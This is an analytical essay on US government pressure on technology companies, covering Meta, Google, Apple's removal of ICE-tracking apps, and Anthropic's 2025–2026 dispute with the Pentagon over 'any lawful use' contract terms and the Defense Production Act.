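Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish anticipatory compliance from an ordinary business choice: timing, the company's stated reason, contact with officials, and commercial motive. A company that changed its policy before an administration took office was not obeying that administration, though it may have been preparing for a candidate it expected to win. The company's stated reason is weaker evidence, since few companies admit to giving in to pressure. Known contact with officials matters most, especially if it came shortly before the change. A commercial motive points towards a business choice, provided the company would have done the same for any customer of that size.

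Defence sales make it harder to tell compliance with informal pressure from ordinary business, because the government is the customer. A developer that drops a weapons ban to win Pentagon contracts is pleasing the government as any seller would please a buyer. The change looks more like compliance if the company is worried about something else the government controls, such as an antitrust case or a tariff.

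| Date and change | Stated reason | Known contact with officials | Commercial motive | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024: OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" use | Clearer, more general rules | Joint work with DARPA; no known demand | Defence work | Business choice |
| November 4, 2024: Meta opens Llama to US defence agencies and contractors | Keeping America and its allies ahead of China | Talks about using Llama; no known demand | Wider adoption of Llama | Business choice, partly to win political goodwill |
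| January 7, 2025: Meta ends fact-checking in the US and loosens its content rules | Too many mistakes; a shift in public mood | Zuckerberg's meeting with Trump, after public threats | Lower moderation costs | Largely anticipatory compliance |
| February 4, 2025: Google drops its pledge against weapons and some surveillance | Democracies should lead in AI | No known demand | Military cloud contracts | Mostly business choice |
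| October 2, 2025: Apple removes apps that track immigration officers | Officers' safety | The attorney general's demand the same day | Exposure to tariffs | Compliance with a direct demand |

The two changes of 2024 happened under President Biden, so the administration that took office in 2025 cannot be responsible for them. OpenAI made its change ten months before the election, when it already had a military customer whose work the old wording seemed to forbid.

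Meta's case is slightly less clear, because it acted the day before the election. It had reason to want goodwill from either candidate, since officials were still debating whether to restrict models that anyone can download. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early version of Llama. Meta's ban on military use had not stopped them, but it did prevent American contractors who respected the licence from using the model for such work. But Meta announced more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, so it must have begun preparing well before the Reuters story.

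The evidence of anticipatory compliance is strongest for Meta's new moderation rules, which concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram, not uses of its AI. Trump wrote in a book published in September 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election. Zuckerberg dined with Trump in November, and Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Meta also faced an FTC antitrust trial. When Zuckerberg announced the new rules, he called the election a cultural turning point and said he would work with Trump against foreign governments that censor American companies. Asked by a reporter that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably."

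Zuckerberg did have other reasons for the change. In August 2024 he had complained to Congress that the Biden White House pressed Meta to remove COVID-19 posts, and he had long regarded fact-checking as a source of trouble. He plausibly wanted the change anyway, but that doesn't explain why he announced it two weeks before the inauguration. The change also gave Meta little protection, as the FTC still took the company to trial in April 2025.

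Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It dropped the pledge two weeks after Trump's inauguration. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a post that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

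Military business is enough to explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge, although the timing suggests political pressure, and the new administration may have made the decision easier to announce. Google had shared in a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022, and its main rivals had already loosened their own limits. The day after it dropped the pledge, Google told staff it would also abandon its diversity hiring targets, citing Trump's executive orders and its position as a federal contractor. It gave no such reason for dropping the weapons pledge.

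### Apple and the ICE-tracking apps

The app ICEBlock let people report where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Apple approved it in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025). On October 2, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced that the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. Her statement opens the *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and other lawyers filed for the app's developer, Joshua Aaron.

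Apple did not comply in advance, because Bondi had already made a demand. Apple said it acted on information from law enforcement about risks to officers. The concern had a basis, since a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas a week earlier, and officials said he had searched for apps that track agents. But Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app for storing and watching videos of ICE activity, which would be much less useful to someone looking for an agent to attack.

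Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington in December 2025. The government replied that he had only assumed officials' criticism caused the removal, and that Apple had its own reasons to moderate its store. Essentially the same argument succeeded in *Murthy*. Aaron pointed out that Bondi had claimed credit for the removal. He also said he had abandoned an Android version of the app because officials warned that he was under investigation. As of November 16, 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Aaron v. Bondi*.

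A similar case in Chicago has moved faster. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group for reporting ICE sightings, which Facebook disabled in October 2025 after the Justice Department contacted it. She sued in February 2026 with the company behind Eyes Up. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for them in April, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting that Facebook and Apple could face prosecution. In August he refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides began exchanging evidence.

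Rosado did better than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* partly because Bondi had boasted in public, while they had to infer the effect of official pressure from a long series of private emails and meetings. An official who made the same demand by phone and never mentioned it publicly would be much harder to sue. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the officials' conduct with an order Trump signed on his first day in office condemning this kind of pressure on online platforms.

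*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026), which Alonso signed on May 5, forbids officials to pressure Facebook or Apple, formally or informally, to keep the group and the app offline. It also required the government's lawyers to notify both companies of the ruling. It does not require either company to restore anything. Goldman (2026), a law professor, points out in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that a court could hardly do so, because what the companies host is their own editorial decision. Goldman concludes that the government has already won in practice, because it kept the group and the app offline for months. An AI developer that dropped a restriction under pressure would be in a different position, because it could restore the restriction itself if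 a court ordered officials to leave it alone. It might not want to if it had come to depend on the new business.

### Pressure on Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's trouble with the White House began over law enforcement uses of its models, months before the argument over military uses became public. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, September 2025) reported that the company had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's policy on surveillance also limited use by the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE.

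One senior official, speaking anonymously, complained that the policy was a moral judgement on how police agencies do their jobs. That official and another worried that Anthropic's terms were vague and that the company enforced them according to its politics. The limits caused practical difficulty because Claude, through Amazon's government cloud, was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. Albergotti added that an agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to ask whether it may use Excel to track weapons.

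The complaint about vagueness was fair. Anthropic prohibited domestic surveillance without defining it, while OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which suggested that lawful police monitoring was acceptable. OpenAI's wording made it easier for a contractor to plan its work. The charge that Anthropic enforced its rules politically had less support. The officials gave no example of Anthropic allowing a use to one administration and refusing it to another, and the company had restricted police surveillance since before Trump returned to office. Anthropic declined to comment.

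On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks meant that the company was frightening politicians into passing rules that would burden smaller rivals, and he blamed it for a surge of state AI laws. Anthropic had also opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states regulating AI. Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic, noting that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government.

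Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in a long post about what he called "inaccurate claims", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He stressed how much the company agreed with the administration. It had praised several of Trump's executive orders on AI, and Amodei had met the president at an energy summit in July. He said he would prefer one national standard to many state laws, but in the meantime he defended Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and exempts those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption is a good answer to the charge of harming start-ups, at least for the California law. Amodei also cited research that found Claude less politically biased than most competing models, a sensitive point because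 Trump had signed an order in July against buying "woke AI".

Under the Supreme Court's test, this pressure was probably lawful. Sacks could criticise Anthropic as harshly as he liked, and neither he nor the two anonymous officials publicly threatened to punish it. But the company had federal business to lose, and Albergotti warned that its politics could eventually hurt that business.

Anthropic's changes to its usage policy in 2025 do not look like concessions to these critics. In August, a month before the officials' complaints appeared, it narrowed a broad ban on political campaign content to cover deception and voter targeting. It also simplified its rules for police customers but said the new wording did not change what it allowed, so the revision would have done little for an agency that wanted to use Claude for surveillance. In November it published a method for measuring political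 bias in its models, which may have been partly an answer to the White House, though it said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. It kept its restrictions on domestic surveillance and weapons and continued to support state regulation of AI.

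## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms, July 2025 to March 2026

In the autumn of 2025, while White House officials were publicly criticising Anthropic, the Pentagon was privately asking the company to drop its restrictions on military use. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include this clause in every AI contract it signs.

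### How a standard clause removes a restriction

When an agency puts the same term in every contract, each supplier either signs, and its restriction on use no longer binds that agency, or loses the sale. The agency doesn't have to accuse a supplier of anything, make a finding of risk or hold a hearing. Because it can show that it treats every bidder alike, a supplier that refuses the term has little basis for a retaliation claim.

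Federal purchasing rules tell agencies to buy commercial software on the licence terms the seller usually offers the public, as long as those terms are lawful and meet the agency's needs. The "any lawful use" clause gets around this default by redefining what the Pentagon needs. Once it has decided that it needs a model for every lawful purpose, a usage policy that forbids any of those purposes doesn't meet its needs.

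The clause also puts pressure on suppliers because each fears that a rival will accept it. If all the leading developers kept a restriction, the Pentagon would have nobody to buy from, but any developer that holds out while a rival signs loses business. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The companies could not safely agree to hold out together, because a competition regulator might call that collusion.

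Anthropic could afford to lose its agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, so the agreement accounted for less than 1% of its revenue.

Israel had already used a similar term. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israeli ministries and the armed forces. In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked finance ministry documents showing that the companies could not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their terms of service. They would face financial penalties for doing so. Israeli officials had reportedly feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw. Google has said that Nimbus customers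 must follow its acceptable use policy, which seems to conflict with the reported terms.

Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost. In September 2025 it stopped providing some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. If the reports about Nimbus are right, Google and Amazon could not have done the same without breaching their contract.

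### From the July 2025 agreements to Hegseth's memorandum

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Besides supplying software, the companies promised to brief officials on how their models were likely to develop, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return they could receive briefings on military operations and threats.

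The papers mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI later defended. The phrase is too broad to prove her point, since "autonomous systems" can mean self-steering drones or programs that sort supply orders. But Anthropic was clearly willing to work close to its own limit on weapons.

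The Pentagon made this agreement while Anthropic's restrictions were in force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only large language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order concerned a model's answers, such as whether it distorted history for the sake of diversity, and did not mention limits on use. It also let officials exempt national security systems. But it established that the government could use contract terms to control how suppliers shape their models, and could charge a supplier for removing a model that failed to comply.

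The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on the order in December. It told agencies to collect documents from suppliers, including their acceptable use policies. At that point the office treated such a policy as a standard document that any supplier would have.

Hegseth took a very different view a month later, in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In a paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

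The strategy also shows why Hegseth regarded supplier limits as an obstacle. He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a unit that switched models would have to check which of its tasks the new supplier allowed. A single "any lawful use" clause avoids that check, but it also removes a warning from the company that knows most about where its model fails.

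### The civilian version

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogue that federal agencies buy from, proposed its own AI clause on March 6, 2026. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Under a second provision, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

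The second provision in GSA's draft went further than Hegseth's memorandum because it would also have restricted technical limits on use. An "any lawful use" clause cancels the customer's promise not to do something, but the software may still block the request. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the draft would also have overridden the supplier's commercial terms, even ones the government had already accepted.

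GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment on the clause. On March 19, after industry complaints, it extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that spring's update to its contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. On June 17, it published a revised version that focuses on protecting government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new text as "pulling back" from the sweeping licence. Suppliers would also get written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ended a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reviewed its terms in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

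### What "lawful" leaves open

Hegseth's memorandum did not define "lawful." The word does exclude some uses, such as tapping Americans' phone calls without a court order, which is generally a crime. But Anthropic's two remaining restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both covered activities that American law partly allows.

Data brokers sell records of where people take their phones, which websites they visit and who they associate with. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read that decision as requiring a warrant for data that anyone can buy. The agency said its analysts had searched purchased location data on phones in the United States five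 times in two and a half years. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

Five searches are hardly mass surveillance, and until recently the labour involved limited what an agency could do with such data. Given a purchased file of a million phones' movements, a large staff might take years to work out who each owner is, where they sleep and whom they meet. A language model that can write and run its own searches, and read whatever else is known about each person, could do much of this in days. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei made this argument, saying that individually harmless records add up to a full picture of anyone's life.

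According to CBS News, officials replied that the surveillance Anthropic feared was already illegal and that the Pentagon obeys the law. Such surveillance is illegal when done by wiretapping, but not when done with purchased data. The officials had a better argument that the term "mass surveillance" is too vague, since it has no settled legal meaning. An analyst studying a foreign network through purchased data will often come across Americans. If a contract bans mass surveillance without defining how many Americans that involves, the analyst can't know what is allowed.

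The rules on autonomous weapons are even looser. No American statute bans a weapon that chooses its own targets. The main control is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews if there is an urgent military need.

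| Use of a model | Present American rule | Anthropic's two limits | "Any lawful use" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping Americans' calls without a court order | Generally illegal | Forbidden on a mass scale | Not allowed |
| Profiling Americans in bulk from purchased data | No general warrant requirement | Forbidden | Largely allowed |
| Suggesting targets that a person then approves | Allowed, under the laws of war | Allowed | Allowed |
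| Choosing and attacking human targets with no person involved | Allowed after senior review | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Shooting down missiles aimed at a base or ship, under supervision | Allowed, usually without senior review | Allowed, by Anthropic's account | Allowed |

A directive is also easier to change than a statute. President Trump's national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore agrees to whatever the rules later permit, unless its contract limits use to what the rules allowed at signing. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what the rules mean, often in secret and with no realistic prospect of a court case.

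The same facts support the government's position. If the law on purchased data is too loose, Congress can tighten it for every agency and every supplier. A restriction written by one company protects Americans only from uses of that company's model, and its managers can later drop it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiate

The talks began in the autumn of 2025 over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that before Claude could join, the company must remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". But The Intercept reports that the breakdown came in talks about classified networks. Both accounts may be correct, because although GenAI.mil was an unclassified network in early 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), Hegseth's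 strategy included plans to run it at every level of classification.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions. Judge Rita Lin's ruling does not list the ones it gave up, but comparing the company's 2024 bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations with its looser Pentagon policy of January 2026 gives a rough idea of how much it conceded. The weapons restriction it defended in the end covered only lethal autonomous warfare, so the military could use Claude for planning and targeting as long as people made the decision to kill.

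From December 4, Amodei and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On autonomous weapons, Amodei was mainly concerned about reliability. He argued that a model that makes things up could hit the wrong target or escalate a conflict by mistake, and that Anthropic's testing had not shown that Claude was ready for such work. He did not say that autonomous weapons were always wrong, and Anthropic accepted in its public statement of February 26 that they might prove critical to national defence. The company said it had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate.

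The reliability argument is limited because the Pentagon tests weapons before it uses them, and an "any lawful use" clause would not force anyone to put Claude in charge of one. Anthropic's surveillance argument would hold even if Claude made no mistakes, and a more capable model would make the problem worse. That argument is about what the law should be, and Michael's objection to a company deciding the matter was strongest against it.

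Michael argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say on how the military uses AI, according to a source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Amodei tried to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, Michael answered that there was "no distinction in our world" between them (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026). This practical objection is reasonable, since an interceptor that protects a ship also protects that ship's ability to attack.

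An Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation seems to have added to Michael's distrust. Michael took it as questioning whether the use was proper. The court record does not show what the executive was concerned about, or that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Amodei told the Pentagon before the deadline that the company had no objection to that use.

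### The dispute over exceptions

The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic offered at the start of December. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's restrictions prevented Claude from helping to stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, who understood him to mean that the Pentagon should call Anthropic and ask. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said its proposals had always allowed missile defence.

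Michael later said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. In his March memorandum, he turned this into a claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the government had never raised that complaint during the talks, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were "very close"* (2026). Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

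Both sides may be describing the same offer. An exception loosens a ban, so Anthropic could honestly regard it as a concession. But a commander who needs permission during an attack depends on someone at the company answering the phone, which the Pentagon could fairly describe as an approval role. If nobody answered, Anthropic could not have blocked Claude, because the limit was only a promise in a contract. The Pentagon would have had to choose between waiting and breaking its promise. Writing missile defence into the contract as a permitted use would have solved this problem, but not other cases that nobody had foreseen.

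### The February deadline

In January, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". Amodei replied on January 15 with a detailed defence of the two limits. He said Anthropic based them on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on a judgement of how the Pentagon ran its operations. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

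The argument was public by then. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and on February 12 he gave an interview to the New York Times. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Each man complained to the other about the publicity.

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He objected to giving any supplier a "veto power", but said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act.

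The Pentagon made a counter-offer. Michael said in an interview that it was willing to acknowledge in writing the laws against military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons. This would have been a small concession, because the Pentagon was already bound by those laws and could rewrite the policies. According to OPB, Anthropic objected that the new draft came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei told Michael that the language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

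By the end, the two sides may have disagreed over only a single phrase. According to a Financial Times report retold by Parameter, the talks collapsed when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete wording about the analysis of data acquired in bulk. Amodei told his staff much the same in a leaked memo. This is one side's version, but it fits the legal position, since bulk analysis of purchased data was the clearest case of surveillance that was legal but that Anthropic did not permit.

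On February 26 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He still insisted on terms permitting "all lawful purposes", so that Anthropic could not jeopardise military operations. He wrote that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Although the Pentagon looked evasive when it refused to rule out in writing what it said it had no interest in doing, a department can have no plans to do something and still object to a supplier's right to forbid it, especially if every other supplier would then ask for the same right.

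Amodei refused the same day, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Anthropic said it would prefer to keep serving the military with the two limits in place. It repeated its offer to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and said it would keep Claude available on the terms it had proposed for as long as the military needed it.

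## The threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026

Two days before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth said he could impose them under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. No president is known to have used the act to make a software company drop a limit on what customers may do with its software, and lawyers disagreed about whether such a use would work.

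### How the Act works

The powers to compel a company are in Title I, mainly in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president can require a company to perform defence contracts before its other work, and can make it accept those contracts if he finds it capable of performing them. This power does not cover employment contracts. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in any manner and on any conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot get enough of it without causing civilians appreciable hardship.

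The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods. It lets the Pentagon put priority ratings on its own contracts, as NDIA, a defence industry association, explains in a guide for suppliers. Contracts with these ratings are called rated orders. Orders rated DO go ahead of all unrated work, and orders rated DX go ahead of both.

A company must normally accept a rated order, and may not charge more for it or impose worse terms than for a comparable commercial order. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, whereas the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives a company 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency, the government can demand an answer within hours.

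The same regulation lets a company refuse a rated order in a few situations, two of which matter for AI. The company can refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". It can also refuse an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It has to apply these grounds equally to all customers, and the Commerce Department, but not the Pentagon by itself, can direct it to accept the order anyway.

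Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was less than a minute of Anthropic's revenue, but its executives would have had to take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to order the company to comply, and a company that defies a court order risks much larger penalties for contempt.

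Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, a company owes no damages for what it does to comply with an order, even if a court later rules the order invalid. If Anthropic had delayed a bank's work to serve the Pentagon, for example, the bank could not have sued for its losses. This makes it safer for a company to obey an order first and challenge it afterwards.

### The reporting duty of 2023

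The government had already used the Act on AI developers, but only to get information. Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act. The president can use these powers to study whether American industry can support national defence, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*.

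President Biden used that power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

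The most detailed legal analysis of Hegseth's threat, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), appeared the day after he made it. It argues that Biden's order, which used the Act to make AI companies report test results, would have helped each side a little. With that precedent, it would have been hard for Anthropic to claim that the Act had nothing to do with AI. But Anthropic could have replied that reporting test results is a far milder requirement than selling a product on the government's terms, and that Republicans had called even the reporting requirement "overreach".

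Hegseth did not say exactly what he would order Anthropic to do. He could have demanded faster access to the existing model, use of that model without the two contract limits, or a model retrained without its safeguards.

### Faster access to the existing model

The government could easily have demanded faster access to Claude. A rated order would have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's commercial customers. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses this priority power for defence purchases, including software and IT services, and that nobody in this dispute questioned it.

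But an ordinary rated order would have left both limits in place, because it changes when a company delivers and the buyer still has to accept the company's regular terms. The priority power would have been most useful if Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude from the military altogether, but Anthropic had offered to keep supplying it.

### The same model without the contract limits

Hegseth most likely wanted the existing model without the limits in the contract. Whether the Act allows that depends largely on whether Claude without the limits is the same product. The government could argue that it is, because the weights and abilities are identical and only the contract terms differ. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

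Rozenshtein describes two ways for the government to proceed. It could place a rated order that specified "any lawful use". Anthropic would try to reject the order because the Pentagon would not meet its regular terms. The Pentagon might answer that Anthropic had no regular terms, since it had already given the military a looser policy than it gave commercial customers. That argument would probably fail, because Anthropic had kept the two disputed limits throughout. The Commerce Department could still direct Anthropic to accept the order, but a court would then have to decide whether the Act allows the government to rewrite a seller's terms. The statute lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which appears to describe a power over the sequence of deliveries.

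The government could instead use the allocation power, whose wording is much broader. If the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate, he might require a company to let the military use its service for anything lawful. A company also has fewer ways to refuse, because the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires it, with few exceptions, to accept and comply with every allocation order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

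The history of the power is less helpful to the government. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian factories. It has been used little since, except during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies. Congress added "services" to it only in 1991. Commerce Department regulations also reserve allocation for cases where supply is too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or where priority orders would severely disrupt the economy. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted permission to use it differently, so the government might have had to change or stretch those regulations before it could use the statute's broad wording.

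Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, which later helped the company in court. In a dispute over the Defense Production Act, however, the same fact would have supported the government's claim that it was asking for an existing product on new terms.

Anthropic's broadest argument would have rested on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. Anthropic could have argued that Congress never clearly authorized the president to decide what a technology company must let its customers do. Rozenshtein points to the Supreme Court's decision, a few days before Hegseth's threat, to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

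The government would have two decent answers to an argument based on the major questions doctrine. First, Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct private companies, so an order to a company under the Act is less surprising than a worldwide tariff under a law that never mentions tariffs. Second, an order about one supplier's contract has small economic effects, even if the principle matters to the whole industry. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine does not fit national security cases. The doctrine would probably have helped Anthropic more against a demand to retrain Claude, because that demand would rest on a bolder reading of the Act.

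If the Act did not cover the demand, Trump could not easily have relied on his authority as commander-in-chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's argument that this authority allowed him to seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

### A model retrained without safeguards

An order to retrain Claude would have required Anthropic to make something it did not sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the Act allows orders of that kind, but he argued that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation that lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply also suggests a narrower reading, at least until the Commerce Department overrides it.

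The government's best argument is that retraining a model could count as a "service", because the Act defines services to include developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this, and compares the demand with the FBI's attempts to make Apple unlock iPhones. The Pentagon would have started from a better position than the FBI, which had only the All Writs Act, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. A judge might still hesitate to make engineers build something that their company designed its product to prevent.

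The Act's exemption for employment contracts could also have been a problem for the government, because an order would have bound Anthropic but could not have stopped the researchers who know how to retrain Claude from resigning.

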